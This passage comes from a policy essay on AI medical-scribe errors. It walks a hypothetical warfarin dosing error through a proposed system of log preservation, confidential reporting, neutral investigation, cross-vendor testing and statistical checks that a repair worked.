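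Medicine has a precedent in the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims against American anaesthetists. Trout and colleagues say it led to best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply and make insurance easier to obtain. As in aviation, new equipment and training were also changing the work, so the pooled claims can't explain all of the improvement.

Insurers might prefer to keep good data to themselves, since it helps them set better prices than their rivals. Trout and colleagues reply that AI changes too fast for claims data to give an insurer a lasting advantage. Getting written reports would be harder, because lawyers who work for cyber insurers have often discouraged them. Even if insurers reversed that habit, companies would still fear that a plaintiff could obtain the report. The pool would also omit errors that never lead to a claim, including every wrong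 dose that a pharmacist corrects.

### The warfarin error under a combined design

These proposals fit together reasonably well. A combined design would require companies to preserve logs, keep mandatory reports of serious harm separate from confidential reports for learning, and give a neutral body the power to see records in the cases it chooses to investigate. The body couldn't punish anyone. Its analysis would stay out of court, but the logs wouldn't. The table follows the tenfold dose through such a system and marks where it would run into trouble today:

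| Step | Under the combined design | Under current law and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Preserve the log** | Once the hospital reports the bleed, the vendor and developer must stop deleting the relevant records | **The path usually ends here.** The recording may be gone once the doctor signs the note, and the developer's copy may last a month or never have existed |
| **Send a de-identified report** | The hospital sends the neutral body the dose, the software version and the text around the error | An American hospital can do this through a patient safety organisation, but it doesn't have to, and its contract may restrict what it says about the product |
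| **Find the cause** | The body obtains each company's logs and has the developer re-run the model | **A surviving record would probably get no further than this.** A patient safety organisation can't compel the companies, and the developer generally needs the vendor's consent to share its content |
| **Warn other developers** | The body sends everyone a test for the fault | No existing channel reaches every scribe developer |
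| **Check the repair** | The body repeats the test, and hospitals sample new notes | Nobody has to show outsiders that the repair worked |

The patient went to a different hospital after the bleed, so that hospital first has to tell the one that wrote the note. Suppose its letter arrives nine days after the consultation. Staff at the original hospital compare the signed note with the recording, hear "one milligram" and report the error. The vendor and the developer each automatically receive an order to keep their records.

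The separate logs show that the model, not the speech recogniser, dropped the decimal point. The developer runs the same prompt 2,000 times on the same version of the model, and the decimal point disappears in 10 runs (0.5%). It never disappears in 2,000 runs on the previous version, so the latest update is the most likely cause. The investigators then replace the patient's conversation with an invented one that contains the same dose. The fault persists, so they now have a test that includes no personal data.

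The body sends this test to every developer and vendor of scribes, and two more vendors find the fault in their own products. Kolt and colleagues argue more generally for telling other developers as well as the government, so that those developers can adjust their own safety measures. Hospitals receive the affected version numbers and dates, search their notes for suspicious doses, and find forty errors.

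According to the vendors' monthly totals, the faulty version wrote 8 million notes, so the forty known cases amount to 5 per million. This rate is far below 0.5% because most notes contain no such dose, and it is a minimum because hospitals will have missed some errors. The body publishes one record with the cause, the forty cases and the combined total of notes, but doesn't give any vendor's share.

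After the developer repairs the model, 2,000 clean runs would be fairly weak evidence that the fault is gone. If the fault still occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 2,000 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.15%. To rule out rates above 0.01%, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs, which software can do without involving a patient.

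Hospitals should also compare a sample of new notes with the recordings, because real consultations include accents, interruptions and drug names that the test may lack. The developer has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a similar check before a developer restarts an AI agent that has caused an incident, but their guidance is voluntary and wasn't written for scribes.

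Hospitals with enough bargaining power can deal with the first obstacle through better contracts. But a contract can't give an outside investigator power over companies that haven't signed it, so that power has to come from a law.
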